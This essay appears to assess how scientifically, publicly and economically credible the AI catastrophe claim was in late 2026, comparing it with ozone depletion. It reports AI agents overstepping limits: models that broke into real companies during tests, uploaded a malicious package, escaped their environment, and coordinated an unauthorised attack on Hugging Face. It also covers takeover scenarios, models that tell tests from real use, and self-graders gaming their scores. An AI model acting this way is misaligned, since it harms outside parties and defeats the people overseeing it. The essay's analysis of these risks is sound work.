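In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy would not count most AI researchers as experts on AI safety. He argues that building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, just as being an expert on cement does not make someone an expert on where to put emergency exits. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this some support. In it, 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental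 convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Most arguments about loss of control depend on this idea.

Yampolskiy's rule has a weakness, because many people go into AI safety already worried, and a consensus among them partly reflects the views they arrived with. He makes this worse by defining scepticism as doubt about the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in the sociology of technology that finds more uncertainty among those closest to a technology than among those one step removed. Anyone testing AI risk should probably count both groups, and give their views extra weight when people with no stake in the answer agree with them.

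In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, went further in September, warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). These are judgements by informed people, not findings. Because the employees chose whether to sign, we cannot infer from the number of signatures what share of the companies' staff agree.

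Experts' forecasts about AI can be too low as well as too high, so they deserve caution. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The experts had greatly underestimated progress on a question that could be checked within months. Their error is a reason to distrust the precision of all these forecasts, though not to raise the estimates of extinction risk, which depend on much else.

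### What the International AI Safety Report accepts

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to the NASA and WMO assessment of ozone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than a hundred experts contributed to it. The report treats it as established that general-purpose AI has improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, and that criminals already use it for fraud and cyberattacks. It treats as uncertain how fast AI will improve from here and how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon in practice.

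The contributors reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to bring it about but were improving in relevant ways. The main official assessment therefore supports several premises of the AI catastrophe claim without endorsing its conclusion. It predates the break-ins that AI companies disclosed the following summer.

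### The critics' case

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers on other subjects. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They describe a fragmented debate full of bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative growth models and calculations of tipping points.

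The examples Bareis and colleagues give weaken the scientific authority behind AI risk. In several papers, the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, which nobody knows how to test for. One predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues also find little on the companies, power supplies and political decisions that any advanced AI would depend on, including who would pay for a rogue system's electricity.

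The review is good evidence that much of the scholarship is weak, but it does not cover all the relevant science. Its search terms were phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so it could miss experiments that measure whether a model deceives its operators but use none of those phrases. The cut-off also excludes everything from 2025 and 2026. The catastrophe claim does not depend on machines being conscious, because a system that competently pursues a badly chosen goal could do harm even if it feels nothing.

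Other critics reject the claim on technical grounds, and some doubt that present methods can produce the necessary systems at all. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In 2009 an AAAI panel was similarly sceptical of both an "intelligence explosion" and large-scale loss of control. Defenders of the claim reply that AI companies do far more than scale up current approaches, and that a terrorist would not need AGI.

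Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, accepts that AI will become very capable but expects people to manage it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises of his argument and Yampolskiy's from interviews on a popular podcast. LeCun holds that AI built to manipulate people will meet equally clever AI assistants that work like spam filters. He argues that countermeasures have followed every technical breakthrough in history, and that new methods spread so fast within the industry that nobody will keep a decisive lead.

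Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require people to write the most complex software ever made, with no errors, and keep it error-free for a century or more while it rewrote itself. The system could also store parts of its code elsewhere. Humanity could not learn from a mistake that caused its own extinction.

Neither argument is conclusive. LeCun relies on past technologies whose failures left survivors to design countermeasures, but whether an AI failure would leave survivors is the point in dispute. Yampolskiy shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. Nobody can guarantee that for nuclear weapons either, and the lack of a guarantee is little help in estimating how likely a disaster is in any given decade.

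Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about what AI can do now but differ over how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Across 209 conclusions about existential risk, the opposing sides also rarely disagreed over current facts, and mostly disagreed over forecasts and causes. The sample is only one podcast's guests, but the finding helps identify the two questions on which new evidence would matter most, and the events of 2026 are relevant to both.

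### What the break-ins show

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions presented the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. They do not include a separate case that UK government testers reported.

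CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a case similar to Anthropic's. The Indian Express (September 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies.

These are observations of deployed technology, not predictions. They show that a capable model can keep attacking despite signs that the target is real, and that a simple human mistake can be enough to let it out. That makes the first step of the loss-of-control argument much harder to dismiss as science fiction. But the testers had asked the models to attack something, and the models acted as if they believed they had permission. Nothing in the four cases suggests that a model wanted to stay free or tried to resist when people stepped in. Four incidents are also little guide to how often such failures happen unless one knows how many tests went as planned.

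An episode at OpenAI bears more directly on the claim. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Because the pause meant giving up development time, it is better evidence of real alarm than a signature on an open letter. Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the unauthorised attack among themselves and left a record of tens of thousands of messages. This makes it difficult to defend one of the older objections on Yampolskiy's list, that AI cannot come up with novel plans.

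Even the Hugging Face break-in was far from a catastrophe. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched how events might progress from there, with agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. That is an argument about future systems, and a tester should record it separately from the break-in. To cause mass death, a system would have to keep running while people tried to stop it, acquire the means to kill on a huge scale, and use them. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about the early steps towards such an outcome, but almost none about the final ones.

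### What faster AI research shows

The other disputed question is speed. People who expect a catastrophe soon often appeal to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

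This supports one of the pessimists' premises. If progress doubles in pace, an improvement that used to take two years takes one, leaving people half as long to prepare. It also makes it hard to keep treating self-improvement as purely theoretical.

It does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself, which would require each gain in speed to produce another at least as large. A comparison of two periods cannot establish that. The restriction to "well-specified tasks" also matters. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical research, separates limited self-refinement from the open-ended kind. It finds that models can usefully train on their own output where somebody can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but that the method degrades without such checks. Systems that grade their own work learn to get high grades without doing the work well.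 If nobody can check the answers in the important parts of AI research, the acceleration may level off.

Faster research does not by itself imply harm, since it might also speed up work on safety. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. The evidence on the speed of research is therefore better than the theory about its consequences.

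### Who controls the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to accelerate. That reason may well be sincere, but outside scientists still have to trust METR's reading of data they cannot see. Checking a finding requires that somebody independent examine the data and that others be able to repeat the analysis. METR was able to examine the data, but the public did not get the access needed to repeat its analysis.

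The first kind was still worth having. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and said it understated the acceleration. Without an outside reviewer inside the company, Anthropic's own account would have gone unchallenged.

It is hard to tell which way developers' interests bias the evidence. Yampolskiy compares AI companies to tobacco firms, which had a strong incentive to deny that their product was dangerous. Some critics suspect the opposite, that companies describe AI as terrifyingly powerful to attract investors. Both motives could operate in the same company, so someone assessing the evidence cannot simply correct for a known bias. O'Donovan and colleagues raise a practical concern about access to researchers. More than three-quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and as research moves into secretive companies,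 it may become harder to find out what researchers think, let alone what they have measured.

CFC manufacturers had much less control over the evidence than AI developers do. DuPont and its partners paid for a good deal of ozone research, but the British Antarctic Survey could measure the atmosphere and publish its readings without anyone's permission. AI developers own the systems that need measuring, including their strongest models, which they often use internally before anyone outside the company sees them.

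An equivalent of the Antarctic readings would need a public body with the right to access those models. It would run the same tests every few months for years, publish every result, and let a second team repeat the work. It could, for example, measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions in a thousand runs under fixed conditions, and how often the people or software supervising it catch this in time.

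Two difficulties would remain. First, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas measuring ozone does not change it. Second, scientists knew roughly how many more skin cancers a given loss of ozone would cause, but nobody can yet convert the rate at which models exceed their permissions into a probability of mass death.

For now, the best independent evidence may come from victims, such as companies that AI agents have broken into. These companies have their own server logs, which the AI developers do not control. But this is a poor way to measure risk, because the evidence only appears after something has gone wrong.

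### Comparison with ozone, and the mark

| | Ozone, 1974 | Ozone, 1988 | AI catastrophe, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | One chemical process, which other chemists could test | The same process, with much more support | Several proposed routes and no agreed model of them |
| What had been observed | No loss of ozone | A hole over Antarctica and a decline worldwide | Break-ins and faster AI research, but no catastrophe |
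| Step from observation to harm | Fairly well understood | Fairly well understood | Disputed |
| Who could measure it | Any group with the instruments | Any group with the instruments | Mainly the developers and those they admit |

The case for AI risk in 2026 rests on more observations than the case for ozone depletion did in 1974. But Molina and Rowland's theory specified what would happen, where and roughly how much, so other scientists knew what to look for. Those who warn of an AI catastrophe have seen worrying behaviour, but they have no comparably specific theory of how it would lead to catastrophe. The case for AI risk is weaker than the 1988 case on every row of the table.

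AI risk scores 1 for scientific authority. A 0 would be too harsh, given the break-ins, METR's estimate and the number of qualified researchers who take the danger seriously. It cannot score 2 while the main international assessment records disagreement about loss of control and outsiders cannot repeat the most important measurements.

Ozone also scored 1 in 1977 and 1987 and led to action both times, so a score of 1 does not rule out success. The scientific authority behind AI risk is weaker, though, because specialists still disagree about which observations would count as evidence of a coming catastrophe. The dispute over ozone was about how large and how certain the damage from one known process would be, which better instruments could settle.

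## Assessing the popularisers, the news coverage and the imagery

The AI catastrophe claim has had well-known advocates for more than ten years, so popularisers are easier to assess than scientific authority was. News coverage and imagery are harder to assess, because most reporting on AI is not about catastrophe and the best-known pictures of dangerous AI come from films. The assessment still concerns the US federal government as of early December 2026.

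### The people who spread the claim

Hannigan distinguishes scientists who popularise, such as Wilson and Ehrlich on biodiversity, from activist authors such as Rifkin, who know the science second-hand. Scientists were the first to publicise ozone depletion and biodiversity loss, but a philosopher and a self-taught theorist spent years publicising the danger of AI before many leading computer scientists joined them.

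Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times bestseller and brought the idea to a much wider audience. It opens with a fable about sparrows who set out to find an owl chick and raise it as a helper before any of them knows how to tame an owl. Elon Musk recommended the book online that summer and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Horváthová cites a report that the book influenced Musk so strongly that he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Horváthová wrongly calls the institute Bostrom's; the physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded it.

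Part of the book's appeal was its storytelling. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's book and in one by Tegmark, but warned that a danger that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is largely self-taught, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked out much of the early theory of how an AI's goals could go wrong. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller that calls for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. Both men are campaigners, but they helped to create the ideas they popularise, so Hannigan's description of Rifkin does not fit them. Their lack of scientific standing gives legislators an easy reason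 to ignore them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how companies might automate AI research. In one of its two endings, AI exterminates humanity. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it, but his comments in September 2026 made clear that he did not accept it.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the claim about AI risk the standing it had lacked. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. Bengio testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Like Wilson, both are working scientists who popularise. Their expertise, though, comes from building neural networks, and AI catastrophe has no field science comparable to Wilson's study of the species he said were disappearing.

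The newest recruits combine Hannigan's two types. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In early September he announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* why he agreed to advise it. He says he is no expert on the danger and until recently worried more about climate change. He agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think seriously about it.

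He also reports Tsimerman's argument that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This helps explain how the claim attracts eminent people who do not think catastrophe is likely. But the calculation assumes the 0.1 per cent reduction, and nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve it. Tsimerman himself expects an international treaty to reduce the risk far more.

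Popularisers score 2. The claim has two bestsellers, a Nobel laureate and a Senate witness behind it, at least as much as nuclear winter had in Carl Sagan. The score does not measure how far the popularisers agree. Senior biologists largely agreed in public about biodiversity, but leading AI researchers are more divided. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who publicly rejects their warnings. Those who give warnings also differ widely on how likely extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone, while Hinton has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent.

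### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe

Counting all stories about AI would badly overstate how much coverage this claim has received. Horváthová cites a study by Chuan and colleagues, which found that leading US newspapers mostly treated AI as a business and economic subject from 2009 to 2018. Even stories about the harms of AI are mostly about harms other than catastrophe.

The largest count of those harms comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected links to about 1.2 million English-language articles that used AI-related keywords between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only those from national news outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking site had rated, and could retrieve the text of 42,853 articles. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them, from 157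 outlets in 27 countries.

About half of these articles (50.6 per cent) reported what Allaham and colleagues call societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception. About a third (32.9 per cent) reported legal risks, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in only 7.24 per cent, less often than cognitive harms such as over-reliance on AI (14.2 per cent) and unsafe content (8.29 per cent), but much more often than environmental damage (1.86 per cent). Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent).

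The 7.24 per cent amounts to about 1,180 articles, or fewer than 3 per cent of all the AI articles retrieved. Across 157 outlets and 34 months, that is roughly one article per outlet every four or five months. The real frequency was probably higher, because paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from retrieving nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted. If the missing articles were similar, each outlet mentioned existential risk about once every two months.

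These figures are rough. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about which category a harm belonged to, and about 15 per cent of its labels in the test sample were plainly wrong. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases the coders had found. Their categories also split the AI catastrophe claim, counting loss of control and nuclear war as existential risks but help with building biological weapons as unsafe content. The 7.24 per cent therefore leaves out some stories about catastrophic misuse. It also includes articles that mention extinction only once.

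Newspaper articles often seem to mention the danger of AI only in passing. Horváthová found 196 relevant articles in 33 UK newspapers between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 30 May 2023. That is about one article a month in each newspaper, and most mentioned the danger only briefly. The number of articles rose through the period and peaked in May, the month Hinton left Google.

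Horváthová then read five of them closely and found that reporters repeatedly quoted an influential person on the danger of extinction and then changed the subject, saying little about how such a disaster might happen. For example, a Scottish article went from the prime minister's meeting with AI executives to what AI might do for Scotland's life sciences. Five articles are too few to show how common this was, and Horváthová openly opposes the focus on distant dangers, which may have affected the reading. However, the passing mentions in the larger collection fit the same pattern.

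Headlines gave a more alarming impression. Horváthová also cites a study by Roe and Perkins of UK headlines from the first five months of 2023, in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, accounting for 248 headlines, or 37 per cent. This is compatible with the 7.24 per cent because Roe and Perkins counted headlines from the months when the subject first became famous, and their theme is broad enough to include dangers well short of extinction. The two figures could be cited selectively to support opposite claims, that the press was obsessed with doom or that it ignored the subject.

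None of these studies includes the twelve-month count the test requires, and they all end before the break-ins and warnings of 2026. The mark for media attention is therefore "at least 1". The burst of stories in September 2026 is enough for a 1, but a 2 requires serious coverage in most months.

A tester could settle this in a few days by choosing perhaps ten American outlets, searching them from December 2025 to November 2026, discarding stories that mention catastrophe only in passing, and counting the months that still have coverage. If at least seven months had such coverage and it took the danger seriously, the mark would rise to 2. The break-ins and warnings make July to September likely to qualify, but the first half of the year is much less certain.

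### Whether catastrophe stories crowd out present-day harms

Some critics object to coverage of AI catastrophe because they think it distracts from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

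Each experiment assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

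This is how far reading about existential risk moved the average ratings:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14* |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
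| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant by the usual standard after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Without a correction, they could expect three or four "significant" results by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about anything else. Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about catastrophe made people think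 AI was more capable of immediate harm.

Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. In the third study, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential harms, and more likely to do so.

These are good experiments, but they test only one kind of crowding out. A participant can give two dangers high ratings, whereas an editor with space for one story on AI has to choose between them, as does a committee with one free morning. Hilgartner and Bosk's argument concerns competition for this limited space and time. The experiments also cannot show the effects of years of coverage, because participants read only five headlines in one sitting.

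After the first wave of extinction warnings in 2023, governments differed in how much attention they gave to AI's present-day harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, so concern about catastrophe had not displaced present-day harms in Washington. The British government's AI summit the following month gave most of its sessions on risk to catastrophic dangers. Its organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the other risks. Campaigners who warn of AI catastrophe can at least be fairly confident that the publicity does not make ordinary readers care less about bias.

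### Whether AI has an ozone hole

AI has no image comparable to NASA's ozone maps, which were made from measurements and showed the damage itself. A model that breaks into a company leaves server logs and messages, which are good evidence but look like any other text on a screen. Picture editors therefore use fictional images. Franzen used an OpenAI image generator to illustrate his sceptical article, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), with a robot staring at a row of knives.

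A phrase can sometimes serve in place of a picture. VICE cites Rachel Carson's "silent spring", which let readers imagine the effect of pesticides as a season without birdsong. It also reports a study by Yale researchers in which people were 13 per cent more likely to call "global warming" a bad thing than "climate change". On this evidence, "losing control" should work better than "misalignment", the technical term for when an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended.

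Ungar's work suggests two criteria for such an image. It should explain the danger through something familiar, as a bridging metaphor does, and make it feel close, as in a hot crisis. The images of AI that people already use compare with the ozone shield as follows:

| Image | Does it explain the danger? | Does it make the danger feel close? |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone shield with a hole in it | Yes. Harmful rays come through where the shield has failed | Yes. People thought of their own skin |
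| Killer robots, as in *Terminator* | Poorly. It suggests armed machines that hate people | No. Robot armies belong to the future |
| Frankenstein's monster | Partly. A maker cannot control what he has made | No. It is an old story about one man |
| "Losing control" | Partly. Anyone understands it, but it leaves out how control would fail | Somewhat, after the break-ins of 2026 |
| "Summoning the demon" | Poorly. It conveys recklessness, but demons are supernatural | No |

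Elon Musk described work on AI as "summoning the demon" in a 2014 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (Oliver, 2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, telling BBC radio in September 2026 that companies whose systems set their own goals were "seeding a new silicon species" that would compete with people for resources. The species image explains more than the demon does, because people know that a stronger species can drive out a weaker one without hating it, but it still gives listeners no reason to think about their daily lives.

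Scientists helped create some of the fiction that now shapes how people see their work. Horváthová describes how Arthur C. Clarke worked with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stories of creations turning on their makers are older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers destroy humanity.

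This long history helps the claim because audiences have often watched AI escape human control in fiction, so a campaigner who warns of it does not need to explain what it means. Reporters can also contrast the old plot with new events. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) begins by calling the loss of control to computers one of the oldest plots in science fiction, then says that it stopped being fiction that summer.

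The same familiarity makes the claim easy to mock. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which Emma Hoes announced the results of her experiments and called the extinction threat "sci-fi doom". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper from 2024, quotes a Washington Post article that traced the risk to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Critics can mock an idea or raise suspicions about where it came from without addressing the argument for it.

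Ozone campaigners had little trouble of this kind, although they took the image of a shield from *Star Trek*, because they used it to explain a loss of ozone that scientists had already measured. With AI, many people know the catastrophe only from fiction, and those who dismiss the films may feel that they have dismissed the danger too. The break-ins give campaigners real events to point to, but these are an early step in the story, not the catastrophe that the films show.

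Politicians can also accept the image and draw a different lesson from it. *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance criticised AI developers for demanding global rules while they went on building advanced systems. The comparison fits, since Mary Shelley's novel is about a maker who refuses responsibility for what he has made. Whereas a hole in a shield suggests a need for repair, Frankenstein's monster mainly suggests that it should never have been made. The comparison therefore makes the companies look guilty and implies that they should stop, but it also gave Vance a reason to reject their appeal for regulation.

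In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) makes the more hostile argument that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about the danger years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which is evidence against this account of the story's origin. Ball's argument is more plausible as an explanation of why the story now gets so much publicity, because reporters listen when a company says that its own product might be deadly.

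Dramatisation scores 2 under the rule, because reporters and politicians outside the campaign use robots, Frankenstein and "losing control" without explaining them, and the rule does not require an image to be accurate. A stricter tester might give it a 1 because opponents use some of these images as readily as supporters do. Either mark should carry the caveat that none of the images suggests a danger as close at hand as sunburn, so the 2 is more like climate change's score in 1997 than ozone's in 1987.

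### September 2026 as a hot crisis

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him saying that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He warned that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and he denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the report. If that figure comes from the site's view counter, it probably includes people who scrolled past the posts and counts some people more than once.

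Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend), publicly agreed with him within a day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent. The BBC story reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) gave the period as the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of frontier AI. Franzen reports that Amodei also warned that AI might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

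The warnings attracted attention because of who gave them and when. Coxon had left his job to speak, and Hubinger still worked for the company he was criticising. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins that summer, so reporters had recent events to connect with the warnings. The warnings added no new evidence about the danger. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate within the range that many AI researchers had given in 2023.

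The sequence resembles the summer of 1988, when a drought made Americans listen to James Hansen, whose earlier warning they had largely ignored. Other researchers had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety before Coxon did, but their resignations drew far less response. In both cases, campaigners had messengers ready but depended on outside events to make people listen.

According to Ungar, a danger in a hot crisis feels immediate, concrete and relevant to daily life. Of these qualities, the September warnings convey immediacy best. Hubinger's timescale of a decade and Amodei's of months are much shorter than those scientists usually gave for climate change, so people could imagine the danger arriving while their children were still at school.

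The warnings were less concrete. "Could kill all humans" describes the outcome but not the method. The break-ins were concrete, but they had killed nobody, and a reader had to take several speculative steps to get from a hacked company to human extinction. People who feared ozone loss had fewer steps to follow, because sunlight already burned them and would burn them more with less ozone.

Reports differ on how much AI worries show in daily life. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) describes American worries about the end of civilisation and cyberattacks as having reached a boil "inside the office and around the dinner table". Oliver, writing from London on 20 September, saw no sign of such worry on the city's streets, where people were reading books and looking at their phones as usual. Both are impressions, and of different countries, so neither proves much.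 They are also compatible, because people who talk about extinction at dinner can still go to work as normal the next morning.

During the ozone scare, people could buy sunscreen. No purchase can protect a family from a rogue superintelligence, and giving up a chatbot would not make anyone who did so safer. Trippenbach and colleagues list related reasons why messages about extinction fail to engage people: they avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the story that relates to their own lives. A more senior messenger would not remove these obstacles.

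The political response soon became part of the news coverage. On 14 September President Trump dismissed the recent concerns, and Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026) reports that he also called them a "SICK conspiracy". Vance's comments on Frankenstein followed within about two days. Senator Bernie Sanders had already agreed with Coxon and promised legislation. Such conflict gives reporters new material, but it also encourages people to judge the danger by which politicians they trust. In 1987, Americans who wanted to know whether ozone loss was serious could look to the Senate's vote of 80 to 2.

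September 2026 therefore looks like a partial hot crisis, because the danger seemed immediate but had little bearing on daily life. The crisis lasted at least until CBS broadcast its report on 27 September and Gowers was working through the question in mid-October, but no count of stories shows how quickly coverage fell afterwards. The 1988 scare over warming ended with the drought, whereas AI companies will keep releasing stronger models, and each new break-in could revive the fear. People may also learn to ignore repeated alarms if no disaster follows.

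An AI failure that stopped wage payments or closed hospitals would meet Ungar's definition far better than any resignation. But it might not help the AI catastrophe claim. People who had lost a week's pay would probably demand protection against cyberattacks and faulty software, which a government could provide without doing anything about the risk of extinction.

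## Assessing the economic incentives for action

In every case so far that led to binding rules, somebody could expect to gain from them. Nobody could expect to profit from acting on nuclear winter, and governments took it seriously without changing policy. The incentives are harder to judge for AI than they were for CFCs, because the companies that might gain from rules would also pay much of the cost.

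### How to draw up the ledger

A tester has to choose a specific remedy before adding up the costs and benefits of action. Requiring companies to test their models would cost them very little compared with what they spend on computers, while a worldwide halt would threaten most of their business. The tally below assumes a remedy between these two, close to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Federal law would require risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

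For each group, the tester records what it would gain or lose from action, how many people or companies share that gain or loss, and how visible it is. The number matters because, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s, a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people with a little at stake each. The tester should also ask whether a substitute exists, since people who can keep most of what they had are less likely to oppose action. Survival is not counted as an economic incentive, because nobody would earn money from it.

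| Group | Likely gain or loss | Who shares it | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that compete on safety | Gain: trust, and rivals who face the same rules | One or a few companies | Anthropic asks for rules, but its profit from them is uncertain |
| Security and evaluation firms | Gain: customers who have to buy | A small field | Clear once a law exists |
| Insurers | Gain: premiums for ordinary AI failures | A limited number of firms | Speculative |
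| Workers who fear replacement | Gain: more time in their jobs | Millions of people | Strong feeling, but mostly about jobs |
| Developers that want light rules | Loss: delays and paperwork | A few companies | Very clear |
| Investors in data centres | Loss: slower growth | A few giant companies and a growing number of lenders | Very clear |
| Governments | Loss: relative power, if rivals do not slow down | A few countries | Clear, though hard to put a price on |
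| Users | Loss: later access to better models | A very large number of people | Small so far |

### Who would gain

Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company attracts staff and sometimes customers by behaving responsibly, and rivals then copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, behaving responsibly gives a company a commercial advantage. But the advantage comes from doing more than rivals, so a law that required the same of every company would reduce it.

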